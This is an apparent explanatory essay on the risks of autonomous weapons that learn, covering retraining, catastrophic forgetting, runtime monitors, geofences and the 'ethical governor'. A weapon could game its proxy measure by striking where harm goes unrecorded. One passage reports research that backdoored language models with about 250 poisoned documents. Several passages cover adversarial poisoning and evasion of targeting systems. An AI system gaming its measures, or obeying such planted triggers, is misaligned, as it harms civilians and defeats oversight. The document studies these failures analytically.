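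In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine a military version. Commanders want fewer enemy fighters in an area, but the weapon measures its progress by how much gunfire it detects, so it begins to attack building sites and firework displays. Competent engineers would probably foresee that flaw. Hua's proposal has a subtler problem, which is that a weapon can directly minimise only the civilian harm that somebody records. It could reduce that number by attacking fewer civilians, but also by attacking at dusk or in remote places, where nobody films the result.

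### Old skills and new conditions

An update can correct one error and create another. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters, so changing them to improve one skill may worsen another. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It quickly lost the first skill while learning the second.

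A weapon could lose a skill on which lives depend. After a summer of retraining on dusty lorries, the drone might lose its ability to recognise an ambulance in snow without anyone noticing until winter.

Engineers can greatly reduce forgetting. Singh and colleagues had their system learn a sequence of tasks in simulation and measured how much its performance on earlier tasks fell. The drop was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. Their system forgets less because it adds new records and leaves its networks frozen. Mixing old pictures into every round of retraining also helps. However, a memory that preserves good lessons may also preserve bad ones. If the drone stores a strike on a water truck as a success, that record stays available for reuse.

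Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. In 2018 Sara Beery and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology trained networks to recognise animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. The networks did well on new pictures from the same cameras but much worse on pictures of the same species from cameras elsewhere, because they had partly learned the background. A drone trained on one stretch of road could fail in the same way on another.

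In war, the enemy also has a reason to change conditions. Colijn and Podar give the example of new uniforms, which make what a network has learned about recognising combatants out of date. A network can adapt to such changes only if it keeps learning. But the corrections come from strikes already made, so the weapon is always learning about the recent past. The Army needed 15 days to write the Patriot correction and get it to Dhahran. If an enemy repaints its lorries every week, an update that takes as long will be out of date when it arrives. Hughes was also sceptical of techniques for moving a trained network to a new environment, arguing that they worked only with simple data. Such techniques have improved since, and the robots that Singh and colleagues tested coped with heavier loads and rougher ground, but these were small departures from tasks the robots had already learned.

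### Feedback that the enemy controls

An enemy that knows how a weapon learns can try to manipulate what it learns. The drone treats fire as proof of a fuel truck, so the enemy could park dummy tankers full of water where the drone will find them. The dummies would not burn, the scores for similar vehicles would fall, and the enemy's real tankers could then drive past. A more ruthless enemy could hide fuel in water company lorries. Each one that burned would train the drone to attack the company's other lorries, and the enemy could film the dead drivers for propaganda.

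Experiments suggest that this may take little false data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted doctored documents in the training data of language models to make them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tried, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers had expected more clean data to dilute the effect, but it did not. Language models differ from a drone's image network, and gibberish is a mild result, but the finding undermines the hope that an army can protect its weapons simply by collecting more footage.

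Secure code does not protect a learning weapon from false data either. Such a weapon constantly needs new sensor data, which an adversary could fake, according to a 2016 post on the University of Oxford's politics blog. A kernel like seL4 can stop an intruder from altering the drone's software, but an enemy that burns lorries on a road to fake data does not need to break in, because the drone's own training program alters the software, exactly as specified.

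Retraining a system between missions gives analysts a chance to investigate why so many tankers have suddenly stopped burning when hit. Nobody does this when the system retrains during a mission, so a few dummy tankers early in the flight could affect every later attack.

### A different weapon after every update

A weapon's test results apply to the version that engineers tested. Engineers can usually trace the effects of changing one line of ordinary code, but retraining may slightly alter millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them which pictures will now get a different label. For practical purposes, the updated drone is a new, untested weapon.

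This objection is close to decisive for systems that learn during a mission. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that weapons able to learn in real time and alter their own programs almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that armed forces need before fielding them. Lundgren and Wood, who are not campaigning against autonomous weapons, argue that the definition of such weapons should not include real-time learning, because that would condemn the whole class in advance.

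Engineers have good safeguards for retraining a drone's network between missions. They can freeze the network during each flight and test every update on a fixed set of cases, including ambulances in snow and other things the drone must never attack, rejecting any update that does worse on them than the previous version. They can then run the new version alongside the old one on real flights, with the old one in control, and examine every case where the two disagree. If that goes well, they can load the update into a few drones before the rest and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back to it (rollback).

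The staged release matters because the fleet shares its software. According to the Hungarian website Corvinak in 2025, mass-produced weapons are virtually identical, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. A network that sends lessons to 500 drones will spread a bad lesson as fast as a good one.

American policy already requires much of this. Under the Department of Defense directive, senior officials must verify before a weapon is fielded that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". Later changes must be tested to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. If the algorithms come to differ substantially from those that officials approved, the weapon needs a new senior review, both before development and before fielding. These requirements are in tension, because longer testing makes a correction safer but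 delays it. The directive does not define how much change is substantial, and many small updates might together produce a very different weapon without any one of them prompting a review.

American rules also lack clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining a system and authorising it again, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). The paper credits M-25-22, a federal memorandum on buying AI, with providing for rollback and for standards that each new version must meet. The memorandum also recommends that agencies keep their own test data, representative of the conditions in which a system will operate.

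Separate test data matter because errors in the strike records can make a safer version score worse. Suppose the engineers test updates on the records of those 100 strikes, and a new version has somehow learned to spare all 10 water trucks. The records wrongly list 7 of the 10 as fuel trucks, so the new version scores 3 out of 10 on them, while the old version, which attacks them all, scores 7. The engineers would therefore reject the safer version. To avoid this, they need pictures of trucks whose loads somebody has checked, which are slow and expensive to collect in a war.

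Rollback also depends on good information, because engineers will use it only if they discover that the new version is worse. If analysts miss 7 mistakes in 10, that may take a long time. Rollback also restores whatever error the update was meant to correct. Even so, a weapon with frozen networks, staged updates and independent tests is much safer than one that changes in flight, and an army that wants the benefits of experience has little reason to allow such changes.

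A spacecraft far from Earth may have to learn on board. Training on board leaves less opportunity to test before use, according to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), so safety will rest heavily on "watchdogs and guardrails", which are control programmes. Their interventions could also give a learning system an error signal before it does any harm, but only for the kinds of error they can detect.

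## Control programmes that keep a machine within physical limits

Control programmes most reliably detect physical errors, such as flying too low, following too closely or leaving a permitted area. Instruments can measure height and distance, and the laws of motion determine how much room a machine needs to turn or stop. Runtime assurance uses both facts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a filter between a machine and whatever is steering it. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and alters or replaces unsafe ones.

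The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has four parts:

- The main controller carries out the mission. It can be as complicated as its makers like, and nobody needs to have verified it.
- The backup controller does something simple, such as braking to a stop. Engineers have verified that it works from a known range of situations.
- The monitor checks each command from the main controller and calculates where it would take the machine a moment later.
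- The switch hands control to the backup if the command would take the machine somewhere the backup could no longer rescue it from.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex and highly optimised main controller. A second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers understand well.

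The monitor checks commands without needing to know how the main controller produced them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety layer therefore gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers need not verify it again when the main controller changes. That partly answers the objection that every update turns a learning weapon into a new, untested one. An update might change which lorries the drone's network recognises, but it could not take the drone beyond a limit that a separate monitor enforces. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller that does not depend on the monitor.

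### The constraint set and the safe set

Engineers describe a machine at any moment by its state, a list of numbers such as its position and speed. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment. To define it, they write each limit as a function φ that is zero or positive while the machine respects the limit:

constraint set = all states *x* for which φ₁(*x*) ≥ 0, φ₂(*x*) ≥ 0, and so on for every limit

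For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30.

A machine can respect every limit and still be doomed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but no brakes could stop it in time. The safe set is smaller. It contains only the states from which a controller can keep the machine within its limits for all later time. If the machine is in the safe set now and the backup takes over, it will remain there:

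if *x*(now) is in the safe set, then *x*(*t*) is in the safe set at every later time *t*

The safe set therefore depends on the backup as well as on the limits. For example, better brakes enlarge it and ice shrinks it. The monitor has to keep the machine inside the safe set because it may be too late to act once the machine reaches the edge of the constraint set.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The distance it needs is:

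speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 20 × 0.2 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 4 + 40 = 44 metres

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the vehicle is at least 44 metres from the obstacle. The vehicle is in the safe set at 50 metres, but at 40 metres a collision is certain even though the vehicle is still in the constraint set.

Suppose the speed sensor reads 18 metres a second when the true speed is 20. The same calculation now gives a stopping distance of 3.6 + 32.4 = 36 metres, so the vehicle continues for another eight metres before the monitor switches. It then travels 4 metres before the brakes respond, brakes for the remaining 32, and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres a second, or 32 kilometres an hour. The error is in the speed reading, so a proof that the monitor's code follows its specification would still have succeeded.

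A wrong model of the vehicle can cause as much damage as a wrong sensor reading. If the speed sensor is accurate but a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking 44 metres from the obstacle also hits it at 9 m/s.

Engineers can add a margin for such errors. If they know the sensor may read up to 10 per cent low, the monitor can treat a reading of 18 as 20 and brake at 44 metres. But it also has to treat a correct reading of 20 as about 22, and so brakes at 54 metres when 44 would have been enough. The margin also protects only against errors no larger than the engineers expected.

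### Switching and filtering

A Simplex switch does nothing until the machine is about to leave the safe set, and then hands over control completely. A newer kind of control programme changes the main controller's command as little as possible. Given a desired command *u*(desired), it chooses the actual command *u*(actual) that

minimises the difference between *u*(actual) and *u*(desired), while keeping the machine in the safe set

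Suppose a drone's main controller orders a 30-degree turn near the edge of its permitted area, and any turn over 20 degrees would take it outside. A filter would reduce the turn to 20 degrees and let the mission continue, while a switch would hand control to the backup, which might fly the drone home. Filtering interrupts the mission less, but the programme has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. The choice between the two methods matters for steering and speed, but not for releasing a bomb, which a control programme can only allow or block.

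Either way, somebody has to devise a backup that works, which is difficult for complicated movements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. The backup produces a complete plan at each step, and the monitor simulates the plan before accepting it. The machine stores the last plan that passed and follows it if the next one fails the check or the check takes too long. A machine that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one to follow, provided that the simulation matches reality and there is a safe way to end a plan, such as landing. In one trial, neural networks steered simulated F-16 fighters across a circle, and two aircraft collided. With the monitor in place, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

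### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The strongest evidence that runtime assurance works comes from real F-16s, where the pilot is the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) lists this as the fourth confirmed save since the US Air Force introduced the system in late 2014.

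According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of the terrain, and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights. The limit it enforces is the surface of the ground, and its backup is a single manoeuvre. It did not need to detect that the student was unconscious, because a distracted or disoriented pilot would have produced the same dive and the same response. The system also must not interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose, so one of its requirements, according to Air Combat Command, is to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow.

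The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count of Auto GCAS rescues, with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. That estimate comes from one of the system's developers, but the rescues are hard to dispute. The Air Force plans to eventually extend the system to more than 3,200 F-35s, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

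These results come from a problem well suited to automatic control, since the ground does not move, surveyors have mapped it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Auto GCAS checks only whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so it would not stop an F-16 from bombing the wrong building.

### Retraining from the monitor's interventions

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over, so an intervention may end the mission. The main controller also doesn't learn from its mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) aims to change both, and so combines self-correction with external control.

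Their main controller is a neural network. A backup takes over when the network proposes an unrecoverable command, meaning one that would, within one time step, put the machine in a state from which the backup could not recover it. The network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A training program simulates what each one would have done, gives unrecoverable commands a large penalty, and adjusts the network's parameters. The network gets control back once the machine is well clear of danger. Each time the monitor intervenes, the network gets an error signal before any harm occurs, whereas the drone that hits a water truck often gets no signal at all, or gets one only after the driver is dead.

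Phan and colleagues first tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target without hitting any of 12 obstacles. The backup braked, turned the rover to a safe heading and drove on. It intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. To measure what the network had learned, they ran the network without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points at several stages of retraining.

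| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 970 |

Early in the retraining, the rover became safer but more likely to run out of time. By the end, it had improved on both counts. Extending the original training by three million steps helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the rover got into trouble.

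The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the backup had to step in during 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the next 9,600. On a separate set of 1,000 starting points, the original network issued an unrecoverable command every time and the retrained one never did. This case resembles a weapon more closely than the rover does, because a rover can brake but insulin can't be taken back out of the blood. The backup can only switch off the pump, so the monitor has to act before the harmful dose, just as a control programme on a drone has to act before the bomb is released.

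A further experiment used a controller balancing a pendulum. Networks trained only on the safe commands that the backup substituted for theirs issued unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalised for their own bad commands issued none. A control programme that corrects a learning system without penalising its mistakes may therefore teach it very little about what it did wrong.

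All of this took place in simulation, with the rover's obstacles in the same places during training and testing. The monitor also had accurate data on the machine's state. Without accurate data, the learning system would learn the monitor's errors. If the vehicle's sensor reads 18 metres a second instead of 20, the monitor accepts commands that take the vehicle to within 40 metres of the obstacle, and training rewards the network for issuing them. A weapon trained this way also would not learn to avoid destroying water trucks, because destroying one breaks no physical limit.

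### Letting the two layers share information

A cautious backup can make a machine almost useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for self-driving cars by letting the neural network and the safety layer exchange information. The safety layer has its own laser-based obstacle detector, which uses geometry instead of a neural network. The detector is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

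An earlier design used the same detector but treated every nearby object as a threat and could respond only with a full stop. In the new design, the safety layer also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are, so it can ease off the throttle instead of stopping for an object in the next lane. It can also alert the network to an obstacle it has missed, so that the network can try to plan another route before the brakes come on.

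Bansal and colleagues made the network fail to detect a stationary obstacle straight ahead. The car hit it in all ten simulated runs without a safety layer and in none with one. When they moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs with the earlier safety layer and in seven with the new one. In a separate simulator, a car whose network received the safety layer's warnings got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The team also proved that, when the network and safety layer share information, the safety layer must not use any output on which the network's own obstacle detector depends, because otherwise a single fault could mislead both.

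This is an advance in reducing unnecessary braking, but the guarantee depends on stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The safety layer also detects obstacles without identifying them. That is enough for a car, which should avoid hitting anything, but a weapon has to distinguish its targets from similar-looking things it must not hit.

Some engineers want to put a Simplex layer around foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe a design in which the AI turns sensor data into an explicit description of the objects in a scene, and the monitor checks proposed actions against it. They acknowledge that mistakes in perception carry over into this description, and recommend that components report "unknown" when their confidence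 is low. That would help with many errors, but not with those made at high confidence, such as a score of 0.94 for a dusty water truck.

### What a geofence can guarantee

Runtime assurance can guarantee that a machine stays within a limit only if the model of how the machine moves is correct, the sensors work properly, engineers can define the limit in terms of what the sensors measure, and there is a safe fallback. A geofence, a boundary on a map that a machine must not cross, meets these conditions far better than the instruction "do not hit civilians".

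| Condition | Geofence | "Do not hit civilians" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The drone's speed, its turning circle and the wind | How people nearby will move and what the blast will do |
| Sound sensors | Position, usually to within a few metres | No sensor measures whether someone is a civilian |
| A limit that engineers can write down | A list of coordinates | Depends on who people are and what they are doing |
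| Safe fallback | Turn back, circle or land | Hold fire, until the weapon is released |

The geofence's weak point is its sensors. An enemy who fakes satellite signals and shifts the drone's apparent position by a kilometre also shifts the fence by a kilometre. Still, engineers can check the satellite position against other instruments, and they know what counts as a correct position. Before a program could apply "do not hit civilians", they would have to translate the instruction into conditions it can test. Designers of control programmes for the rules of war attempt this translation.

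A Swedish test in January 2026 shows where a geofence could fit. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a small drone flew over a snowy range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. A person pressed the button to start the mission. The developer kept a pilot on standby and a connection open throughout, but the pilot never had to step in. The software ran on a small onboard computer, and *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) reports that the drones do not need outside communications to work. But *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

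How well such a map protects depends on which program enforces it. If the software that ranks targets also checks the map, one error in that software can defeat the limit. In a Simplex design, a separate monitor would hold the map and block any attack outside it, whatever the ranking program had chosen. The developer's account, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), mentions no map or geofence, but it may describe other flights, because it names a different aircraft and different target vehicles from those in the press reports.

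Scaleout's figures suggest that a geofence would be practical. The drone flies at roughly 20 metres a second and takes about 30 milliseconds to process an image, during which it travels 60 centimetres. By combining many images, it estimates a target's position to within one or two metres. A margin of a few tens of metres would comfortably cover those errors. Scaleout also plans to send retrained networks to whole swarms automatically. A geofence in a separate monitor would still hold after each update, without being verified again.

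A geofence does not protect people inside it. Whoever sets the boundary of a test range can also clear the range of people. A commander who sends a drone to a twenty-kilometre stretch of road can confine the drone to that stretch, but the water company's lorries use the road too.

### Why a simple monitor is not enough

Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving a self-driving car's monitor its own perception, simple enough to verify, could not work, although the idea appealed to them at first. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively; tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when there is real danger; and sensitive, meaning it prevents harm across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three, because being both tolerant and sensitive takes sophisticated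 perception, which nobody can verify.

A monitor simple enough to verify can fail in snow. A car's laser scanner sends out beams and measures how far each one travels before something reflects it. In a snowstorm, many beams bounce off nearby snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake when more than a certain share of the beams come back early. If the threshold is low, the car brakes for snow on an empty road, but if it is 10 per cent, the monitor misses a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams than that. An algorithm that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify.

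Existing systems are not tolerant, sensitive and verifiable at the same time. Automatic emergency braking often acts too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive. Systems that use the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive, but are unlikely to be verifiable.

A control programme can interrupt a weapon more freely than a car, because sudden braking on a motorway can kill people, while a drone that needlessly holds fire usually just fails to destroy its target. An army could therefore give up tolerance and block every attack when the drone's heat sensor detects anything warm in the open within fifty metres of the target. That rule is simple enough to verify and would spare many bystanders. It would also block an attack on a fuel convoy because a stray dog was nearby, and commanders who lost enough targets this way would be tempted to switch it off.

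Jackson and colleagues propose certified control as a way to keep all three properties. The main controller must send the monitor a certificate with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main controller can choose which ones to include but cannot alter them. The monitor checks the signatures and whether the readings support the action, but does no perception of its own. This uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which is also why a small proof assistant can check a proof that took an AI months to write.

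In the snowstorm, the main controller can use software of any complexity to discard the snowflakes and select laser beams that passed between them and travelled far down the road. Each selected beam is physical evidence that its path was clear. If the beams cover the car's whole path densely enough, no obstacle above a certain size can be there. If the main controller cannot find enough of them, the monitor blocks the action. This check relies on working sensors and brakes, but it does not require the neural network to be right. Jackson and colleagues built a version for a race car and formally verified the laser certificate.

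A drone could use a certificate like this to show that the open ground around a truck is clear. It could not use one to show whether the truck carries water or fuel, because a laser beam reflects off both kinds of tank in the same way. The drone could therefore send the monitor only genuine readings and still be about to attack the wrong truck.

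## Control programmes that check attacks against the rules of war

The ethical governor is the best-known attempt to turn the rules of war into conditions that a program can test. The roboticists Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, demonstrated it in simulation in 2009. They named it after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to regulate their speed. The US Army paid for the work, and *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, describes part of the project as creating an artificial "conscience" for a robot.

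The governor sits between the software that chooses an aircraft's actions and the controllers that move the aircraft and release its weapons. Any lethal force the main software proposes must pass through the governor, which can allow the attack, change the weapon or release point, or suppress the attack altogether. After suppressing an attack, the prototype continued its mission. The governor also reports the rule behind each refusal, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative. The arrangement resembles runtime assurance, but with legal limits instead of physical ones.

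### The order of the checks

The governor has two kinds of rule. When its condition is true, a prohibition forbids an attack and an obligation calls for one ("enemy convoys must be engaged"). Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its forces may fire in a particular operation. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

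Each rule is a short record with a plain description for the operator, a switch that turns the rule on or off, and a logical condition. The condition for the rule that protects cultural property was:

target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark

Perception software labels each possible target, for example as a "combatant", and gives a number for how certain the label is. People set the minimum certainty before the mission. The governor then goes through the following questions and stops the attack if the answer to any of them is "no".

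1. Has someone authorised lethal force, is there a military need for it, and has a person accepted responsibility?
2. Does the certainty of the label reach the minimum?
3. Are the conditions of all the active prohibitions false?
4. Is the condition of at least one obligation true?
5. Is there a weapon and a release point that would cause an acceptable amount of damage?

The fourth question means that the weapon holds fire unless somebody has ordered this kind of attack. In an essay published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin stressed that the obligation has to come from a human commander. This requirement is a good safeguard, because if the staff forget to enter an obligation, the army only loses a target. Forgetting a prohibition is much more dangerous, because the third question cannot stop an attack on an ambulance if nobody has entered a rule about ambulances.

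### Estimating the damage

The governor answers the fifth question by estimating how many people each possible strike would kill and how much it would destroy. The prototype used such estimates for an attack on a small convoy.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
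| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The designers made up these values for the demonstration, as well as the scale that sets how much collateral damage is acceptable. Each target has a military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and even high damage at level 5.

The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It goes through the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's level of necessity, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it suppresses the attack.

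This procedure finds the least harmful release point for one weapon, which is not always the least harmful attack. The search ends as soon as the biggest bomb has an acceptable release point, so the governor never checks whether a smaller weapon would kill fewer people.

### The cemetery and the taxi

The designers tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone patrolled an area with two zones where it was allowed to attack, and the targets had a military necessity of 2. The designers set the main software to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

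In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside an attack zone and the software had identified them with confidence, so the main software proposed an attack. But the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which met the prohibition's condition, so the governor suppressed the attack and reported the reason.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition ruled out the convoy as a target, and the rules of engagement called for attacks on convoys. The governor then searched for a place to drop a GBU-12 and found a release point where the blast would not damage the hospital or the apartments. No release point removed all danger to civilians, but necessity level 2 tolerates low collateral damage, so the governor allowed a strike that might kill the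 people in the taxi.

The taxi example shows how much the outcome depends on the order of the search. By the designers' figures, a Hellfire endangers non-combatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If the missiles' chances of success were independent, firing all four would have a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy. A commander might well accept 59 per cent instead of 90 to spare the taxi, but the published procedure does not offer that choice.

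Both scenarios were demonstrations, and neither measured how often the governor allows wrongful attacks or blocks lawful ones. The simulator also supplied the hardest facts to establish, which are what each object was and where it stood. The scenarios do show that a program can apply coded rules in a fixed order and explain a refusal. That would be useful on a real drone with an accurate map, because hospitals can be marked by their coordinates, as geofences are.

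### Nineteen wrong labels

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan acknowledged that the design depends on a "major assumption" that machines will be able to tell targets apart accurately and judge how certain they are in the confusion of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin listed this among the "daunting problems remaining".

In this invented example, the assumption is nearly true. A drone flies over 1,000 objects, 50 military and 950 civilian. Its classifier correctly flags 45 military objects and wrongly flags 19 civilian ones.

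| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Civilian | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

If the drone attacked all 64 objects that the classifier flags, 19 of the attacks, or about three in ten, would hit civilian objects. This is true even though the classifier is right about 976 of the 1,000 objects and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the civilian ones.

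An ethical governor that reads the same labels would approve attacks on all 19 civilian vehicles if each scored above the minimum certainty, stood inside the attack zone and was far from any protected site. Because the vehicles are labelled "military vehicles", the governor would find no violation of its rules. Even if those rules were perfect and the code proved correct, the program would have no information that the vehicles were civilian.

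The share of flagged objects that are civilian rises as targets become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were military, the same classifier would find 9 of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the 990 civilian ones, so about two in three flagged objects would be civilian. An army that tests its drone on a range full of tanks may therefore greatly overestimate how reliable its flags will be in places with few military targets.

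Raising the minimum certainty reduces the share of attacks that are wrong. A stricter setting might flag only 30 of the 50 military objects and 4 civilian ones, so about 12 per cent of attacks would be wrong. Arkin points out that a machine can be this cautious because it does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a soldier might shoot first. The governor's designers suggested that a drone could also manoeuvre for a better view when its certainty was too low. Neither measure helps with the dusty water truck described earlier, which scored 0.94 when the minimum was 0.90.

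### Snow, tyres and cardboard boxes

Assuming a fixed error rate is optimistic, because bad weather and deception raise it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets in images, identified one about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved quickly since then, so these figures probably understate what the newest systems can do. The drop in snow is more worrying than the 60 per cent figure, because an army that knew only the average would trust the system too much in winter.

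People can also deceive these systems with very simple tricks. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent six days training a detector to recognise Marines. On the seventh day, all eight Marines who tried to reach it undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed the two under the box, whom a human guard would presumably have noticed.

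Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres make it hard for many image-recognition models to identify an aircraft.

Other tricks produce a specific wrong answer. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network they targeted classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames. They had designed the stickers for that network, and an enemy might find this harder to do with a secret one. But when such an attack works, requiring a minimum certainty offers little protection, because the pattern can push up the score for the wrong label. Sensors are also vulnerable. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the record of an expert meeting in Geneva, includes a warning about deliberate spoofing from Darren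 Ansell, an engineer at the University of Central Lancashire.

Most of these tricks hide military objects, so their direct effect is to make the weapon overlook targets. The danger to civilians comes from the army's response, because commanders will be tempted to lower the minimum certainty if too many disguised lorries get past. In the example above, with a lower minimum, the weapon might find 48 of the 50 military objects but flag 60 civilian ones, and more than half of the attacks would then hit civilian objects. The governor would not prevent this, because it would enforce the new minimum just as it did the old one.

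### Can a program judge proportionality?

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, raised two objections to the governor. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey called it a "back-end system" that depends entirely on perception software others have yet to develop. The governor could not by itself distinguish a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. Sharkey also argued that better perception would not solve the problem, because the law gives no definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.

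Some of this criticism is out of date and some was unfair. Sharkey wrote that the governor had no inference engine, but the 2009 prototype included a simple logic interpreter. Sharkey also thought that limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, might come within fifty years. The Swedish drone ranked several objects and bombed an engineering vehicle 14 years later. Today's general-purpose AI models can also do much of the common-sense reasoning that Sharkey thought machines might never do. For example, a model can infer that a tanker near a hospital may be carrying fuel for the hospital's generator. But it still needs evidence of where that particular tanker is going, which an aerial picture may not contain.

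Sharkey's argument about proportionality has held up better. He distinguishes the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that cause the least collateral damage from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The American military already had software for the easy problem, known as "bugsplat". If there are 200 children in a school near the target, software might find a bomb that kills only 50 of them, but that does not make the attack proportionate.

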